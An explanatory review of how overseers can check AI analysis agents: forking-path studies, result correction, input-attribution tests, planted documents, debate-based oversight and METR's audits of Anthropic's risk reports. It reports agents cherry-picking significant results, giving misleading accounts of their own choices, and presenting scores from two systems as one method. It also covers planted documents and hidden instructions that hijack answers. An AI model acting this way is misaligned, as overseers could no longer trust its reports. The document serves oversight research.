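### One dataset, opposite conclusions

Agents that analyse data also choose which outcome to measure, which people to include and which statistical model to use, and different reasonable choices can lead to different answers.

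*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a stated belief affects these decisions. It used four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received a short paragraph describing its supposed view, along with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

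On all four questions, agents with opposing views reached different, and often opposite, conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

Two agents ran essentially the same simple model and found a small negative effect. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as a finding, while the one with pro-immigration views wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and tried another. A statistician could defend either response, so an overseer who read only one trace would have little reason to object.

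Miao and colleagues could see the bias develop because they logged every model. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the sides explored different kinds of analysis, and grew again when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, for example, analyses of the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while analyses of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The agents with pro-immigration views analyzed new arrivals more often.

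An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the 160 reported analyses, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of the 40 they examined. For each analysis, the AI and the experts received a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 others. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that agents assigned different perspectives reached different but defensible conclusions.

### Asking for a compelling finding

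Newer models seem to resist assigned beliefs. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment on corrected data and counted the agents that reported statistically significant results matching their assigned views. A result was significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported such results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did.

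But the newer models still selected results when the request encouraged it. The researchers simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Four leading agents reported a significant effect between 54 percent of the time (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98 percent (GPT-6-Luna, which had ignored its assigned views on immigration).

An agent can cherry-pick evidence without inventing any. The trial measured nine outcomes at two dates, which allows 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60 percent of the time. Testing each outcome separately at the trial's four sites would allow 72 tests and raise this to about 98 percent. The agents were partly following instructions, since they had been invited to explore. They had also been asked to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, but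 a reader who looks only at the significance level would still be misled.

An agent's own account of its choices may not help show whether it cherry-picked the evidence. In another test, GPT-6-Luna looked for a compelling result in real data on immigration. It tried six outcomes and described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose one because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate".

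### Agents that gave up their best claims

Other agents have shown no sign of cherry-picking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or keep testing until something was significant. The logs and code contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to strengthen a claim. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. In a further run, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

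The graders still rejected both Opus papers. David Africa, who graded one of them, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. The agent behind the other paper tried a few ways of detecting changes in a dataset, found that none worked and concluded, on too little evidence, that no method of that kind could.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports a clear case of cherry-picking by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to improve a system that matches pictures with captions. One version of the system found the right caption 79.0 percent of the time but the right picture only 0.1 percent of the time. Another version had the reverse problem, with 79.26 percent for pictures and 0.1 percent for captions. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. Both scores were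 real, and the researchers caught the problem only when they verified the results.

The simulated trial experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers knew that the true effect was zero and ran about a hundred trials with GPT-6-Luna. The two case studies can't show how often agents cherry-pick, but they show that an agent under pressure to publish doesn't always do it. The wording of the request probably matters a lot, so an overseer should ask to see it.

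### Fixing the plan in advance

In preregistration, researchers publish what question they will ask, what data they will use and how they will analyze it before they see any results. Readers can then tell a planned test from one the researchers chose because it worked. A plan for the drug review might name the ten studies and require the system to open all of them. For a larger pool, the plan could require a random sample. An overseer could then compare the plan with the retrieval log.

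Gunsilius and colleagues note that fully specifying the analysis in the prompt prevents this kind of selection but gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Another option is to split the data, so that the agent explores one part freely and somebody else runs the chosen test once on the part the agent has never seen. This also limits the agent and leaves less data for each step.

Preregistration works best when the data doesn't exist yet. If a company already has the ten studies, it can run its system privately until it gets a favourable answer and then register the plan that produced it. It could also register several plans and mention only one, so an overseer needs the full list of the company's registrations.

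The same loophole exists when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. They can try prompts on the model until one gives the answer they want, then register that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close it:

1. The researchers develop their method on current models.
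2. They register the prompts, settings and analysis, along with exact rules for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, but a prompt tuned to earlier models might still work on it. To test this, Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were common. In the other, they compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories.

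In 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20.

About a quarter of the false effects therefore survived, though the threshold for the diaries was low. A result counted as false evidence if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, which would happen about 31 percent of the time if the model were guessing. An ordinary significance test would require 59. The protocol is also slow, because the researchers have to wait for a new model.

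### Running many analyses

If nobody fixed the analysis plan in advance, an overseer can compare the reported result with the results of many other reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues had agents with positive, negative and neutral views on immigration generate more than 6,000 analyses of the same data. After review, 4,392 remained, of which 71 percent gave a negative estimate. The whole set cost about $100.

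The m-value is twice the share of analyses in this set whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. A small m-value means that few reasonable analyses would have given such an extreme answer. One human team reported a negative effect 12 standard errors below zero, which is overwhelming by the usual test, but its m-value was only 0.03.

An overseer could treat the drug review similarly. Of the 120 possible sets of three studies, only 4 consist entirely of favourable studies, so the m-value is 2 × 4/120, or about 0.07.

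The m-value depends on which analyses are in the set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make extreme negative results look more normal. A result can also have an unremarkable m-value even if it was selected from several. For example, GPT-6-Luna's finding about immigration had an m-value of 0.23, although the agent had picked the clearest of six estimates.

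Gunsilius and colleagues therefore test whether the agent's choice depended on the result. Their method adjusts the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one reported:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with its p-value.
2. Software draws many smaller random samples of the data and runs the reported analysis on each. It separates the samples where the p-value is at least as low as the original from those where it is higher.
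3. Fresh copies of the agent receive samples from both groups, with the original prompt, and choose their own analyses.
4. The software compares how often they choose the original analysis in each group and raises the p-value if they favour it when it looks good.

For the immigration finding, the copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others. From these counts, the agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis when it looked this favourable as it was overall. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.0123 by 2.42 gives about 0.03, so the result was weaker than reported but still significant.

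The next table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant before and after this correction.

| Data | As reported | After correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials with no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real studies with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials with a smaller real effect | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials with a larger real effect | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

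The correction removed nearly all the false findings but missed about half of the smaller real effects. A test chosen in advance would have missed only about a fifth of them, so preregistration is better when possible.

Rerunning the agent also takes a lot of computation, with up to 640 runs for each finding in these tests. The method covers only the agent's choices, so if a person reads the first results and rewrites the prompt, the reruns can't reproduce that decision. It also relies on the agent to describe its analysis correctly and to judge whether two analyses match. An overseer who isn't allowed to see the data can't run the method and would have to ask the company or an independent auditor to do so.

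## Testing which inputs changed the answer

Even if an overseer knows which documents a system opened, they don't know which ones affected the answer. A report can cite a study that made no difference and depend on one that it never mentions. To find out, somebody has to change the inputs, run the model again and compare the answers.

### Cited sources and influential sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds the sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds the sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a study, nothing it read may support the resulting claim, even though the study caused it.

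A model can also cite a source for a claim it learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original number had relied on its training. Six small open models did this for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims. The four largest of them attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. Automated checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from training.

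### Leave-one-out testing

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove one input at a time:

1. Run the model on all k inputs and record the answer.
2. Remove one input and run the model on the rest.
3. Measure how much the answer changed.
4. Put the input back and repeat with the next one.

This takes k + 1 runs, or 11 for ten documents.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a tester can compare these probabilities with and without the document. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

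influence of document i = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where the sum covers all possible answers x, p is the probability with every document present, and q is the probability without document i. The result is zero if removing the document changes nothing.

Suppose that the drug review can only answer "effective" or "ineffective". With all three studies, "effective" has a probability of 0.9. Without the first study, it has a probability of 0.6. The influence of that study is

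0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

If the system always gives the likelier answer, it outputs "effective" both times, and a tester who compared only the answers would miss the study's influence. Comparing the answers' probabilities could reveal it, but Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't provide them, so testers often have to compare texts.

### When two documents say the same thing

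Suppose two of the favourable studies report the same trial. If the tester removes either one, the model still has the other and gives the same answer. Each study then appears to have no influence, although removing both might reverse the conclusion.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three AI agents supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them still leaves 14 points, so leave-one-out testing gives each a score of zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each agent adds across every order in which the agents could join. The first agent to join adds 14 points and the others add nothing. Each agent is first in a third of the orders, so each gets about 4.7 points.

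*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents. The exact calculation needs a result for every combination of documents, which means 64 results for six documents and more than a million for 20.

Long reports often repeat the same fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a report that gives the same figure, 92 percent of voters, in two charts and two passages of text. They tested four models on questions whose answers appeared in more than one place. When they hid only the location listed in the benchmark, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they had found, only 20 to 53 percent did. For 41 to 56 percent of the answers, hiding one location therefore made the answer seem independent of the fact when it wasn't.

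Software that found the copies and hid them together closed 78 percent of the gap in three of the models. An overseer could similarly use provenance records to find all the papers on one trial and remove them together. This would show whether the answer depends on the trial, but not which paper the model used.

Leave-one-out testing can show little influence for a passage that the model used, because the model may also have the same information in memory. When Abbas and colleagues asked their questions without any documents, the models still gave the original number for 10 to 60 percent of the claims that they had taken from the passages in the main test.

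### ContextCite and its successors

Testing every sentence of a long document takes many runs. For a text with 98 sentences, leave-one-out testing needs 99 runs. In one example, ContextCite used 32.

For each run, ContextCite removes a random selection of sentences, on average half of them, and records the probability P that the model would still write its original statement. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

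ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈.

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight w₁ estimates that sentence's influence. Normally, 32 results could not determine 98 weights. But a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so ContextCite can estimate the weights with a fitting method that sets most of them to zero.

The equation adds up the sentences' effects, which makes it unreliable when they interact. Yuan and colleagues found that when a fact appeared in several places, ContextCite split the credit among the copies. The main copy received only about a third of the score that a fact appearing once would get.

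Later methods reduce the computation in other ways. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriBoT, which reuses calculations between runs, tests groups of passages before individual ones and uses smaller models in place of the original. *Jevidence* (2026) trains an estimator to predict leave-one-out results from the model's attention, its internal weighting of the words in its input.

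Liaw and colleagues also prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the input. To estimate all leave-one-out results to within ε, their method needs on the order of √ln(1/ε) / ε runs. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 would take about 215 runs, whether the prompt had 10,000 tokens or a million. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals. The proof also assumes that the output changes smoothly as pieces of the input fade out. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on only 12 passages with a model of about a billion weights, and they acknowledge that removing each passage in turn might have been faster.

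### ProvenAI's four labels

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine leave-one-out testing with a check of citations. Each retrieved document gets one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In Faizan and Alharthi's worked case, a system was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It retrieved ten documents, correctly identified both men as American and cited the right two sources. A citation check alone would have given it a perfect score. After removing each document in turn, the researchers labelled one cited source "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". They found that seven of the eight uncited documents were influential, and suggest that passages about other American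 filmmakers reinforced the answer.

The scores support a less interesting explanation, which is that the small model, with 3 billion parameters, may have reworded its answer whenever the prompt changed. ProvenAI's software could not obtain probabilities, so it used a substitute score that gives 80 percent of the weight to changes in the answer's words and 20 percent to changes in its citations. The ten documents averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document, including the one behind the "hallucinated citation", changed most of the output.

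The threshold adds to the problem. It is the median score for each question, unless that falls below a fixed minimum, so about half the documents count as influential by design. Ties can raise that share, and must have here. The labels therefore show which documents mattered more than others, but not whether any of them mattered much.

The case also can't show how common uncited influence is. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the influence test for the full run, because it would have needed 11 runs per question, or about 81,000 in total, so they report influence only for individual examples. The four labels would still be useful with a better measure and a fixed threshold, because an overseer might not think to open an influential document that the report doesn't cite.

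### Changing the order and layout of documents

A tester can also keep every document and change only its position or layout. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 answered everyday questions by searching the web. Selvam and Ghosh saved the complete transcripts and chose 113 pairs of pages that appeared to support the same fact. They then swapped the two pages or changed the layout of one, kept everything else the same, and had the model write the final answer again.

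The model cited a page 0.50 more times per answer when the page used headings and lists than when it gave the same facts in ordinary paragraphs. The effect on whether the model cited the page at all was too small to distinguish from chance.

The order of search results affected the agent's citations less than the original searches suggested. In those searches, the agent cited 85.1 percent of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8 percent of those that first appeared fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same page above its rival, its chance of being cited rose by only 7.9 points, and in a further test with 56 pairs it didn't change. Much of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first.

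These results show which inputs the model visibly credited, not which ones it relied on. Xiao and colleagues found that input order can still affect an agent's conclusions by influencing its later searches.

When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical runs, 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. If a system's answers were equally unstable, removing ten irrelevant documents one at a time would appear to change the answer once or twice by chance. A tester should therefore first run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the answer varies on its own.

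### Planting a known false value

Another test replaces an important input with a false one to see whether the system detects the error. For the dosing system, a tester could copy the record of a seven-year-old who weighs 28 kilograms and change the weight to 82. If the system recommends 820 milligrams without comment, the recorded weight determined the dose and the system did not detect the conflict with the child's age. If it still recommends 280 milligrams without comment, it probably got the weight from another source.

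The tester has to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory. One model also kept to the original date more often when the change was larger, 16.3 percent of the time when they moved dates by more than a century compared with 4.6 percent when they moved them by two to five years. In about a quarter of cases, their largest model, with 14 billion weights, gave the false value but objected to it. The others almost never objected.

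In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials with no planted fault. Telling the models to check every result didn't improve detection.

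Whether a system recovers from a false value depends on what else it can read. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) altered the results that tools returned but left the source tables intact. In one task, the tool attached the correct revenue to the wrong shop. Across three agent frameworks, success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. In a separate test, agents that took a second look at the data got at least 47 of 48 answers right when that look returned correct data, and none right when it also returned false data.

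A tester needs the retrieval log to interpret a failure. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same planted error and the same outcome even though only one of the agents saw evidence against the error. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds one false summary to a collection that still contains the records refuting it, so the evidence is always available, but an agent may not open those records.

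### Signs of planted documents in the model's attention

Planting false values tests how a system handles errors that the tester already knows about. To look for unknown planted documents, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, examine how the model divides its attention among the documents while it writes. They measure how evenly it does so with entropy:

H = −Σ w × ln(w),

where w is each document's share of the attention, adjusted for length. If five documents get equal shares, H is about 1.61. If one gets 80 percent and the others 5 percent each, H falls to about 0.78. Attention tended to concentrate on planted documents, and the model was also more confident in its answers, so a detector that looked for uncertainty would have missed them.

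Their detector, D-SCAN, combines several measures of this kind. On three question sets, it scored a case with planted documents higher than a clean case 83 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also worked when the planted documents did not change the answer.

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN with one open model of 8 billion weights and one method of writing planted documents. Their questions required evidence from several documents, so the model's attention was spread out in the clean cases. When a single honest document contains the whole answer, attention would probably concentrate on it too. Half the test cases contained planted documents, and if such cases are much rarer in practice, most alarms could be false. D-SCAN also needs access to the model's internals, which outside overseers of closed models rarely have.

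Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention measured influence nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but much worse on another, which is another reason to be cautious about using it.

### Choosing what a person should check

Suppose a system read 40 documents and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours. If removing any one of three documents changes the conclusion, the person can check those three in half an hour. Removing documents this way is more precise than use-weighted sampling because it separates the documents that affected the answer from those the system only opened.

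When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document to take over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. A model also judged its own answers more accurately when it received only the most influential sources instead of the whole text.

An overseer should still check a few of the low-scoring documents at random, because an influential document can score low if another document duplicates it. The scores also cover only what the model read, so they can't reveal the seven studies that the model never opened in the drug review.

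An input can strongly influence the answer and still be wrong. In the dosing system, the recorded weight determines the dose whether it is 28 or 82, so its influence is high in both cases. The hospital can use the test to see that the weight is worth checking first, but not to find out whether it is right.

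## Letting a second AI or an outside auditor read the data

To find out whether the child really weighs 82 kilograms, somebody has to read the nurse's note or weigh the child. If the overseer isn't allowed to read the note, a second AI model or a human auditor with special access could read it and report back. The overseer then has to decide how much to trust the report.

### Judging a story without reading it

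*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a judge can answer questions about a text that only its advisers can read. The texts were science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The judge, a person or a language model, saw the question and both answers but not the story.

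In consultancy, one model that can read the story argues for an answer over three rounds while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. In debate, two models that can read the story argue for opposite answers, and each sees what the other said in earlier rounds. Both kinds of transcript are limited to 900 words, so adding a second adviser doesn't give the judge more text.

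The advisers could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The advisers could also reason privately before each turn, so the judge read their arguments but not their reasoning traces.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
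| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. So would believing every consultant, because half of them argue for the wrong answer. If a is the share of right consultants that convince the judge and b is the share of wrong ones that do, then

accuracy = (1 + a − b) / 2.

At 54 percent, the model judges believed right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For people, the difference was 56 points.

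The advisers behind these figures ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is long out of date, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The effect of persuasiveness may matter more for stronger models. To make an adviser more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more from the added persuasiveness than those arguing for the right one.

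The researchers measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated d points above its opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so an advantage of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. Each model got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive models.

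### Less impressive results on other questions

Debate had a mixed record before 2024. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, report that two early studies, in which people debated about stories hidden from the judge, found no significant benefit. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

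Their own experiments covered nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When judges could not see the source text, they did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when they were given the text. On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped weaker judges little or not at all. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study.

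Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what happens when an AI system reports its own conclusion. A lone adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. An overseer who can't see the data is probably better off with an opponent, since accepting a wrong dose usually does more harm than rechecking a right one.

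People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The GPT-4o advisers could cite reference sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was small and could have been due to chance.

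A lone adviser can often mislead a judge. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant was right and 63 percent when the consultant was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in about half of their sessions with a wrong consultant.

Debate may have helped less here partly because nobody can settle a claim about masks by quoting one paper. When the question is about a story, the answer is somewhere in the story, and a debater can quote it.

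### Why an opponent helps against selective quotation

Suppose that one of the drug studies contains the sentence "The drug reduced pain in adults under 40 but had no effect in older patients." An exact-match check would treat three quotations from it as follows:

| Quotation | Result | What the judge would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug reduced pain in all adults" | Unverified | Nothing, if the judge ignores it |
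| "The drug reduced pain" | Verified | It worked only in younger adults |
| "had no effect" | Verified | It did work in younger adults |

The check stops an adviser from inventing words, but an adviser can still mislead the judge by leaving words out. A lone adviser who argues that the drug works has no reason to quote the second half of the sentence, but an opponent does, and can expose the omission with one short quotation.

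An opponent also helps with claims that no quotation can support, such as "None of the ten studies found any harm." That claim covers everything the advisers read, so a lone adviser can make it with little risk of being contradicted. In a debate, the opponent could refute it with one verified sentence reporting a side effect. If an opponent that has read all ten studies and is trying to win can't find such a sentence, the judge has some reason to believe the claim.

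In the original drug review, an opponent with access to the whole pool could have quoted the unfavourable studies that the system never opened. The judge would have learned that such studies existed, but not necessarily how many. Each debater gets the same number of words, so a pool with 99 favourable studies and one unfavourable study could seem evenly divided. The judge could ask both sides how many studies support each answer and let each challenge the other's count.

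### When both debaters miss the error

Suppose two models debate whether the child's dose should be 820 or 280 milligrams, and both read the chart that gives the weight as 82 kilograms. The software verifies the quotation "weight: 82 kg" because those words are in the chart. The model arguing for 280 could point out that the patient is seven, but it cannot show the true weight. A planted document can mislead a second reader in the same way, as probably happened to the checking agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

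Two debaters can also make the same mistake, especially if they are copies of one model, as they were when Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy. If one copy misreads a table, the other probably will too, and then neither will point out the error to the judge. Models from different developers may be safer, but they can still share errors. A jury of models from three companies did only somewhat better than a jury of OpenAI models alone.

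The debaters can quote only documents they can obtain. If the company gives both models only the three favourable studies, the opponent has to attack those studies or argue from general knowledge. An opponent that can search a public register of trials could at least report that seven more exist. The overseer, not the company, should therefore choose what the opponent may read.

The experiments also made the judge's task easier than it would often be in practice, because one of the two answers was always right. If two models debate whether the dose should be 820 or 800 milligrams, the judge can pick a winner and still approve nearly three times the right dose. The researchers also ran the quotation check themselves. An overseer who can't see the studies can't run it, and a company that ran it could mark invented quotations as verified. One solution is to run the check in an attested program,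 on studies whose hashes the laboratories have already published.

Every verified quotation also reveals some of the data. This is harmless with a science-fiction story, but a single sentence from a medical chart can identify a patient. When even short extracts are too sensitive, the overseer needs a delegate who can read all the data and report only a verdict.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

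METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has acted as a delegate of this kind for the public. It has reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the public version of one of these reports, with some material removed. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, makes eight numbered claims and describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

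*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

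The reviewers were examining a company's argument rather than a model's reasoning trace, but the public was in much the same position as an overseer with a readable trace and no data. Outsiders could follow the eight claims and look for gaps between them, but they could not have learned from the public version that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold examples of what monitoring misses, since they could help somebody evade it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says in general terms that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company gives evaluators access to such information so that they can share evidence and conclusions with the public.

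METR (2026) found a simpler error in its earlier May review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about model use had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered this a significant problem, along with the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

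### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another METR assessment shows how a true statement can leave readers with the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

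The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though, as Brinsa notes, the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the published report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

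### Who controls the evidence and the text

A delegate can be honest and still have seen only what the company chose to provide. For a September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, supplemented by a small number of its own tests. The company may also have a say in what the delegate publishes. The terms of three of METR's assessments differed on both points:

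| Assessment | What METR examined | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and METR's own tests over ten business days | It could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | It could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
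| Research speed-up, November | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The review that Anthropic had the power to veto had nothing removed, while the one based on much wider access had most of its best evidence removed. A delegate who sees more secrets has more material that the company will want to remove, so wider access can improve the verdict while making it harder for the public to check.

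A statement about the redactions makes up for some of this. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. If that statement is true, readers can put more weight on the report's published evidence.

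A delegate who has both the redacted and unredacted versions can also judge whether the redactions are misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare the public text with the full one.

### How independent the auditor is

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment unpaid. In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people, and that Anthropic supplies their hardware and workspace and cannot veto the risk analyses they publish.

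Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw over conflicts of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. Anthropic can take away METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor.

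The October review only partly addresses these weaknesses. It shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic even when Anthropic could veto the text, but readers can't tell from it what METR might have missed or phrased more gently.

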